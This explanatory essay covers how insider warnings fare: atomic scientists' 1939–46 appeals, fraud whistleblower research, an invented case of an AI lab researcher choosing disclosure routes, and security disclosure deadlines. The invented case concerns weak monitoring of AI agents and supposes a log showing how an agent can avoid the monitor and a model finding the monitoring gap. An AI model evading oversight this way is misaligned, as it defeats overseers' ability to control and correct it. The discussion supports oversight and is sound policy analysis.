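Even if a law protects insiders from retaliation by their employers, it can't make anyone act on their warnings. AI insiders have been speaking up for only a few years, and many of the outcomes are still unclear, but older cases have had more time to produce results. The scientists who built the atomic bomb appealed privately to officials during the Second World War and campaigned publicly after it. Economists have studied a large set of corporate frauds to find out who exposed them and what happened to those people as a result.

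### The letter to Roosevelt, 1939

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He worked on a letter to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein, whose name any official would recognise, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised the president.

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR*, Einstein (1939) wrote that recent research on uranium called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". His requests were modest. For example, he suggested that someone could speed up the research by finding private donors and industrial laboratories with the right equipment. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

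Sachs delivered the letter in person on 11 October. The US National Archives' page, *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, credits the letter with launching what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. But the work began slowly. Roosevelt first set up a small advisory committee, and the government committed to building a bomb only after British scientists reported in 1941 that it was feasible.

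The letter succeeded only in the narrow sense that it persuaded officials to act. The fear behind it also proved exaggerated, because Germany never came close to having a bomb. Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

### The Franck Report, June 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and some scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's branch in Chicago, wanted to prevent a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. They wrote a report for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the Interim Committee he had set up to advise on atomic policy.

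*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. A larger arsenal would not make the country safe either, because an enemy could destroy its cities in a surprise attack. Safety therefore depended on international control of nuclear weapons. This required trust, which a country would find hard to win if it had used such a weapon without warning. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

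The committee also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if they were right, an arms race was coming anyway, and using the bomb would start it sooner. The United States needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, so it would gain by keeping other countries uncertain about the bomb.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

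The Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning. On 16 June its scientific panel, made up of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who wanted to go ahead could therefore cite scientists at least as eminent as Franck.

It is uncertain whether Stimson read the report, but he probably knew what it argued. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes a memo of 26 June in which an assistant summarised the report's main arguments for him. The memo also mentioned telling Stalin about the bomb before using it, an idea that many of the scientists favoured, including some who did not support the report. This did not require giving up the attack. The Interim Committee had just recommended it, and in July Truman told Stalin, vaguely,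 about a powerful new weapon.

Seniority did not help much. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, and he failed too. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, later said that the scientists felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall" and that they could talk to somebody in Washington but never got a reaction.

The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement.

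### Szilard's petition, July 1945

Szilard had already tried to reach Truman privately that spring through James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memo. Szilard then began collecting signatures.

Szilard's version of 3 July asked the president to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, and he rewrote it to attract more signatures. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 69 co-signers. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

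Secrecy limited support for Szilard's petition, because many Manhattan Project workers did not know they were building a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how military authorities stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, another project site, because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

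General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and disliked Szilard, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. This route allowed Groves, a determined opponent, to hold the petition until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

Groves also looked for a way to punish Szilard. He asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British, but found nothing he could use. The other signatories were less famous and had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two government lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. He concluded that officials had probably used the lists for retaliation. Few signatories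 continued in weapons work after the war, but some signatories had moral objections to it, so the departures don't show how many people the government punished.

### The campaign over atomic energy, 1945–46

After Hiroshima the existence of the bomb was no longer a secret, so the scientists could address Congress and the public. In October 1945 Truman backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission of military and civilian experts. The American Physical Society says the bill threatened people who broke its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

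Groves testified for the bill, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to it because they wanted civilian control and the freedom to exchange research. They lobbied members of Congress and talked to newspapers. TIME's *The Atomic Age*, written at the time, reports that a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" had begun to overhaul the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

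In November they formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that gave civilians control. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and to the small role it left the military. The Senate still passed it on 1 June 1946, according to Atomic Archive. Truman signed the final version that summer.

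FAS says in *Our History* that it was "instrumental" in passing the act. The federation has an interest in claiming credit, and the Department of Energy notes that several legislators also opposed the first bill. Still, TIME's report makes this episode the best evidence of the four that pressure from insiders restrained the government. But Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. The federation also failed to achieve its larger goal, international control of atomic energy.

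| Episode | Addressed to | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | President Roosevelt | Watch uranium research and help speed it up | A small committee, then years later a full bomb programme |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Secretary of War Stimson and his advisers | Demonstrate the bomb before any attack and seek international control | Rejected |
| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | President Truman | No use unless Japan had refused published surrender terms | Never reached Truman |
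| Campaign over the atomic energy bills, 1945–46 | Congress and the public | Civilian control and freer research | Largely granted on civilian control |

### Why officials built the bomb but would not hold it back

Officials acted on the request to develop the bomb but not on the two requests to hold it back. This is consistent with governments listening to insiders who offer them power and ignoring those who ask for restraint, but the cases differ in too many other ways to prove it.

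Einstein wrote before the government had a policy on the bomb, and a man the president knew delivered the letter. The 1945 appeals arrived only weeks before the attack, after years of heavy spending, and they passed through people who disagreed with them. Officials also badly wanted to end the war. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper account, says most were unwilling to approve any course that could prolong it. A request to build something new might also have failed if it had come that late.

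Historians disagree about how open Truman's decision was. Burr quotes Robert S. Norris's view that it was "a decision not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real decision between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. If Norris is right, the scientists failed mainly because they were late, and even a perfectly delivered petition would probably have changed nothing.

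The fourth episode is the only one in which scientists fought a government plan in public, and they won much of what they wanted. But other circumstances had also changed. The war was over, Congress had not yet voted, some legislators already supported the scientists, and the scientists were famous for having just built the bomb. All four episodes involve one technology, one government and many of the same people, so they provide much less evidence than four independent cases would.

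In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, an exception to the simple version of the pattern, although it did so to keep them from foreigners. "Pacing the Frontier" requests help with slowing down, and that request is closer to the Franck Report than to Einstein's letter, which Sanger and Volz said the paper deliberately echoed.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud covers far more cases. The best-known study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The economists started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only cases against large American companies and removed those that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom.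 Most companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have involved negligence rather than fraud.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the problem. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees accounted for 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators for 13% each. Auditors accounted for about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%, although detecting such problems is part of their job. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with bigger settlements and fines, the media's share rose to 24%.

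The study probably understates what employees contribute, because it would credit the media when a reporter had acted on an employee's secret tip. It also credits only whoever raised a problem first. It does not count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* had already raised the problem. Similarly, if a company investigates an AI incident after a newspaper story, the story could have come from an anonymous employee.

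Financial rewards made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The share of lawsuits that were frivolous was lower in healthcare, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged baseless accusations.

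By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 affected who exposed fraud. They had only about two years of data after the law passed, so they could easily have missed a gradual change. The result is still awkward for supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which offers similar protection but no reward. Staff at AI companies might occasionally qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act, for instance if their employer lied about a model's security to win a federal contract.

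### What happened to the employees who came forward

More than a third of the employee whistleblowers in the study hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. A lawyer for James Bingham, a whistleblower at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

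The 82% figure calls for caution because the study has only 27 employee cases. Without the anonymous ones, the figure represents roughly 14 people out of 17. Their accounts are allegations, and the researchers could not always tell whether someone lost a job for complaining or complained after losing it. The sample also covers large frauds that became public, so someone who reported a small problem to a reasonable manager would not appear in it.

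The figure is also biased in the other direction, because people who expected to suffer most presumably kept quiet. The researchers warn that the consequences they observed are therefore likely to be milder than those the average employee would face. They also looked only at frauds that came out through someone outside management, so their figure can't be used to compare the danger of going to a regulator with that of going to a manager. The studies of internal hotlines described below did not measure retaliation.

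### Internal reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic also uses, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

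*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives more detail on an earlier version of the study. The two researchers measured how actively companies used their internal whistleblowing systems and compared companies one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between an average company and one that used its system more than five in six others did.

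| | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

Heavier use of the hotline was not associated with more reports to regulators. This is some evidence against the fear, which managers sometimes have, that encouraging complaints will only produce more trouble. A hotline may receive no reports because nobody trusts it.

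But the study shows an association, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits for other reasons. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the companies using their systems most actively tended to be older and more profitable, while those with weaker governance used them less. Promoting a hotline might not, by itself, reduce a company's legal bills. Most of the evidence also concerns problems that compliance officers know how to investigate, such as harassment, theft, workplace safety and accounting. An engineer who wants to delay the company's next model is asking executives to give up something they want, which a report of theft does not do.

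### Where fraud research fits AI, and where it doesn't

Fraud breaks a law and usually leaves documents. An investigator can compare the accounts with the bank records, and shareholders can estimate what they lost. Some AI concerns are similar, such as a company's failure to run a safety test it promised, which an investigator can confirm from its logs. The fraud studies are reasonably informative about such cases, including the career risks of reporting them.

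They are less useful when the concern is a forecast, because the company can honestly disagree and there may be no victim yet. The atomic scientists are a better comparison, since they too had to persuade officials of a future danger. Roosevelt eventually acted on their exaggerated fear of a German bomb, while Truman's advisers set aside the scientists' good estimate of how long the American nuclear lead would last.

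Both records leave out quiet successes, as does the public record of AI companies. Economists find frauds through lawsuits, so they miss frauds that nobody discovered and those a manager stopped early. Dyck and colleagues say their data therefore can't show how well internal controls work. The atomic record has a similar gap, because historians know about the Franck Report and the petition from papers that survived in government files. A scientist who changed an official's mind in a private conversation would probably have left no record.

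## One safety concern taken through each route

This example is invented but borrows from real cases. A safety researcher in California works for a large frontier developer that is testing a new model internally. The company's monitoring software reads about a tenth of what the model's agents do, and at night nobody on duty has the authority to stop a test. She has a table of the monitoring figures and a written reply from her managers saying that closing the gap would delay a release due in six weeks. No agent has misbehaved so far. In its safety framework, the company promises "appropriate" monitoring but doesn't define it, so she can't point to a clear breach of any law. An evaluator is embedded at the company, which has no government contracts.

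The timings in the table are rough guesses.

| Route | What she could disclose | Who could act | How soon | What protects her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Everything | Directors, through the chief executive | Days, if a director takes it up | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act |
| Embedded evaluator | Whatever the evaluator's agreement allows | The company, once it sees the findings | Days to check, weeks to publish | The company's written permission |
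| National security official | The danger in outline; trade secrets are risky | The White House or a department | Days in a crisis, otherwise unpredictable | SB 53, on the same conditions |
| Member of Congress | Questions worth asking | A committee, if its chair agrees | Weeks for a letter, months for a hearing | Uncertain |
| California's attorney general | The figures and the managers' reply | The attorney general, if the company may have broken a law | Months | SB 53, on the same conditions |
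| Open letter | A general demand, without the figures | The company, its rivals or a government | Weeks | Numbers, and possibly labour law |
| Public resignation | Her opinion and her reasons for leaving | Anyone who responds to publicity | Hours to be heard, months for a result | Very little |

The board is the only recipient in the table that can order the company to fix the problem. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires might not reach directors until after the release, so she would do better to write directly to the board member who chairs the safety committee.

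*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that staff can use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the act protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. She could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified her. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify people who report anonymously, and nothing in the act explicitly stops them from trying.

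The evaluator could independently confirm her claim by comparing her table with the company's logs. Before contacting the evaluator, she needs to read its terms to find out whether she can talk to it without involving the company.

What the attorney general can do depends largely on what the company has said in writing. SB 53 requires the company to follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company also sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. If the company claimed in any of these documents that it monitors all its internal tests, her table contradicts that claim, and she may have a violation to report after all. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million per violation. Without a suspected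 violation, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene.

The attorney general can also forward her report to the federal government or the state legislature. The report is exempt from California's public records law, but LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't require the office to keep her identity confidential.

National security officials can move quickly. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the government invoked export controls three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Export controls wouldn't improve the company's tests, but an official could still call the chief executive.

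SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", and LawAI warns that this term may not include members of Congress. She could give a member's staff only one good question, such as what share of agents' actions the company monitors and who can stop a test at night. Even a question may reveal something confidential, so she should talk to a lawyer first.

An open letter could demand that somebody with the power to stop tests be on duty at all times, without revealing that nobody is, but collecting signatures would take time. If she resigned instead, she could speak immediately, but she would lose her unvested shares and couldn't see whether the monitoring improved.

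### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose her evidence includes a log showing exactly how an agent can avoid the monitor. Publishing it would help anyone who wanted to copy the method. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly recommends giving regulators evidence in confidence when it details defences against rogue employees, because a malicious insider could exploit it. She could still show the log to the board, to an evaluator with suitable access, or to the attorney general, who must strongly consider public safety and security before passing a report on. She could also use the public routes for a statement that leaves out the method.

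If the company is a defence contractor and the tests fall under the contract, federal routes become more attractive and the Californian one less so. Under the contractor statute, she could report a "substantial and specific danger" to Congress or the department's inspector general. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the risks and nobody can say when they will materialise. Her figures would help show that the danger is specific, but showing that it is substantial is harder when no agent has misbehaved. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. She could share any classified material only with cleared officials.

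Now suppose she has only a general opinion, that AI companies test their models with too little supervision. The attorney general and the evaluator would have nothing to investigate. Whistleblower law probably wouldn't protect her either, because she isn't reporting a specific danger. But going public would be much less risky, because she wouldn't be revealing confidential information. An open letter suits this case well, since hundreds of colleagues may share her opinion and she can sign without quitting. She should first check whether she has signed a non-disparagement agreement.

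The last change is that the officials she hopes to warn want the model deployed quickly. They might play down her concern, or hear mainly that the model is powerful. This is plausible. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and fix flaws in government software while also trying to stop depending on Anthropic. An official who relies on a model may not want to hear that its tests should stop, so she could present her concern as a reliability problem. If that seems unlikely to work, she could go to the board, the evaluator or an official who doesn't use the model.

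### A rough comparison of the routes

A simple formula makes the trade-offs easier to see:

value = (chance of being heard × chance that the listener can and will act × harm avoided) − harm from disclosure − personal cost

In the next table, 100 is all the harm that poor monitoring of this model might cause. The slower routes get only 50 for harm avoided because they would probably take effect after the release. **Every number is illustrative**, and someone who knew the company could reasonably choose very different ones.

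| Route | Heard | Acts | Harm avoided | Harm from disclosure | Personal cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 60% | 30% | 100 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Embedded evaluator | 80% | 20% | 100 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| National security official | 30% | 20% | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Open letter | 60% | 10% | 50 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Attorney general | 50% | 10% | 50 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Member of Congress | 40% | 10% | 50 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
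| Public resignation | 70% | 10% | 50 | 2 | 10 | −8.5 |

The board ranks first by a small margin. If the chance that directors act were 25% instead of 30%, the board and the evaluator would tie. If the chief executive has already persuaded the directors that the tests are safe, 5% might be more realistic, and the board's value would drop to zero.

The table counts only one company's tests, and the ranking reverses if the harm extends far enough beyond them. Suppose every frontier developer has the same weakness, and public pressure or a new law could fix it everywhere. If harm avoided rises from 50 to 500 for the open letter, the resignation and Congress, their values become 28, 23 and 16, all higher than the board's. The open letter's value exceeds the board's once harm avoided is above about 283. Much of the disagreement between people who favour quiet warnings and people who favour public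 ones may come from different estimates of this number. An insider has good reason to stay inside the company if the worry is about a particular test, but not if it is about the race between companies.

The estimated value of going to officials is also sensitive to the assumptions. If officials want the model deployed quickly, the chance that they act might fall to 5% and the harm from disclosure might rise to 5, which would lower the value of this route from 2 to −6.5.

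Putting a career and a catastrophe on the same scale is questionable. If 100 stood for thousands of deaths, a personal loss of 3 would be absurdly high. Setting personal losses to zero leaves the top five routes in the same order but makes every value positive. So in this example, personal loss affects whether she speaks at all more than which of the better routes she picks.

The formula also treats the routes as alternatives, but she could use several. An evaluator's finding would make the board more likely to act, and a dated refusal from the board would make her more credible to a legislator.

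### What order to tell people in

If she reports privately and the board ignores her, she can usually still resign and explain why publicly. A public statement can't be withdrawn, and it may make the board defensive. This favours starting privately, as long as she doesn't promise silence in a severance or settlement agreement.

With six weeks until the release, she might plan like this:

1. In the first few days, see an independent lawyer, check the safety framework for promises the company isn't keeping, and write to the board's safety committee. The letter should ask for something specific, such as a person on duty every night who can stop a test.
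2. In the same week, talk to the evaluator, if the company's rules allow it.
3. If nothing has changed by the third week, go to the attorney general with any suspected violation, or to a national security official if the danger is serious but apparently legal.
4. If the tests still continue, approach congressional staff, and look for colleagues who would sign a letter.
5. Consider a public resignation last, and decide beforehand which facts to leave out.

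Another poorly monitored test runs every night she waits. Step three also comes halfway to the release, when the company has even more reason to refuse a delay, so she may want to overlap the steps more than the list suggests.

The other drawback of writing to the board is that it identifies her early. If the figures later reach a newspaper, she will be the obvious suspect, even if someone else leaked them. The company could also restrict her access or dismiss her before she has told anyone outside. This is a reason to make a protected report to an authority early, though to show retaliation she would also need evidence that the company knew or suspected she had made the report.

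The order changes in an emergency. If an agent were breaking into another company's servers, she should first call whoever can switch it off, then call the authorities if nobody does. She might also skip the board if she had good reason to think executives would destroy the logs.

### How computer security researchers handle disclosure

Computer security researchers face a similar problem when they find a flaw in someone else's software. Publishing the flaw immediately helps attackers, but reporting it privately may achieve nothing. They usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes this as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

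CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, acts as an intermediary between researchers and vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it passes reports to the vendor, keeps the researcher's name private on request, and normally publishes the vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It tells vendors its publication plans beforehand and publishes their side if they disagree.

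Deadlines matter because vendors can otherwise delay fixes indefinitely. Google's Project Zero team looks for undiscovered flaws. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team then set a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in its count within that time. This is Project Zero's assessment of its own policy, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) also cites research from 2010 in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up fixes.

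AI is now shortening the deadlines.

| Organisation | Normal deadline |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, for flaws its models find | 90 days, falling on 1 January 2027 to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others |

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that language models make attackers more likely to find a flaw that a researcher has found but not yet made public. The models also help attackers work backwards from a fix to the flaw. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand said that ten people had reported a flaw in an online shop before he did. In another case, researchers agreed to keep a Linux flaw secret for five days, but it became public within hours because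 others had found the same type of flaw.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose flaws they hadn't had time to fix. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers would "burn out and give up". By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had already disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for only 629, about one in eight, though many of the reports may have been recent.

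The researcher in the example could use some of these practices in her letter to the board, by proposing a fix and setting a date for an answer. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that from January the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days. She could similarly ask the board to let the evaluator look at the problem if she has no answer by her date.

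She could also disclose that she had made a report without revealing its contents. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would disclose that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. If her evidence were hazardous, she might eventually say publicly that she had reported a monitoring problem on a certain date and received no answer, though even that could breach her confidentiality agreement.

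### Where the comparison fails

Project Zero's researchers don't work for most of the vendors whose software they test, so those vendors can't fire them. The researcher in the example works for the company she would be reporting, has signed a confidentiality agreement and could lose her shares. CERT/CC tells people to consider the legal implications of a non-disclosure agreement before reporting a flaw. If the researcher told the board that she would publish in 30 days, the company could treat that as a threat to break her contract.

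Vendors also know that Project Zero carries out its threats, because it has published details of unfixed flaws 95 times. An employee can usually make such a threat only once, and her managers may reasonably guess she is bluffing.

A software flaw is easier to check than a poorly monitored test because another expert can often reproduce the flaw and test the fix, while nobody outside the company can rerun its internal tests. Monitoring is also a matter of degree, so if the company raised its coverage from a tenth to a half, she and the board might honestly disagree about whether it had solved the problem. Even with software, Project Zero found it so hard to agree with vendors on what counted as fixed that it stopped basing its deadlines on whether a flaw was fixed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) adds that the existing system has no precedent for judging the impact of flaws in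 machine learning.

When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Google Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that the flaw doesn't need to be secret if the vendor doesn't consider it a security problem. She could similarly argue to her managers that if they think the monitoring is adequate, they should have little objection to an evaluator examining it. But their refusal alone wouldn't entitle her to publish the figures, because a contract can protect information that isn't dangerous.

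Publication also does less good here than it does for a software flaw. Users who learn of an unfixed flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature, but the public can only protect itself from a test on a company's private servers by pressuring the company or the government.

The argument for short deadlines applies better to her case. Security researchers worry that an attacker will find the flaw during the waiting period. At her company, the model might find the gap in the monitoring during that time, and the agents have another chance to find it every night.
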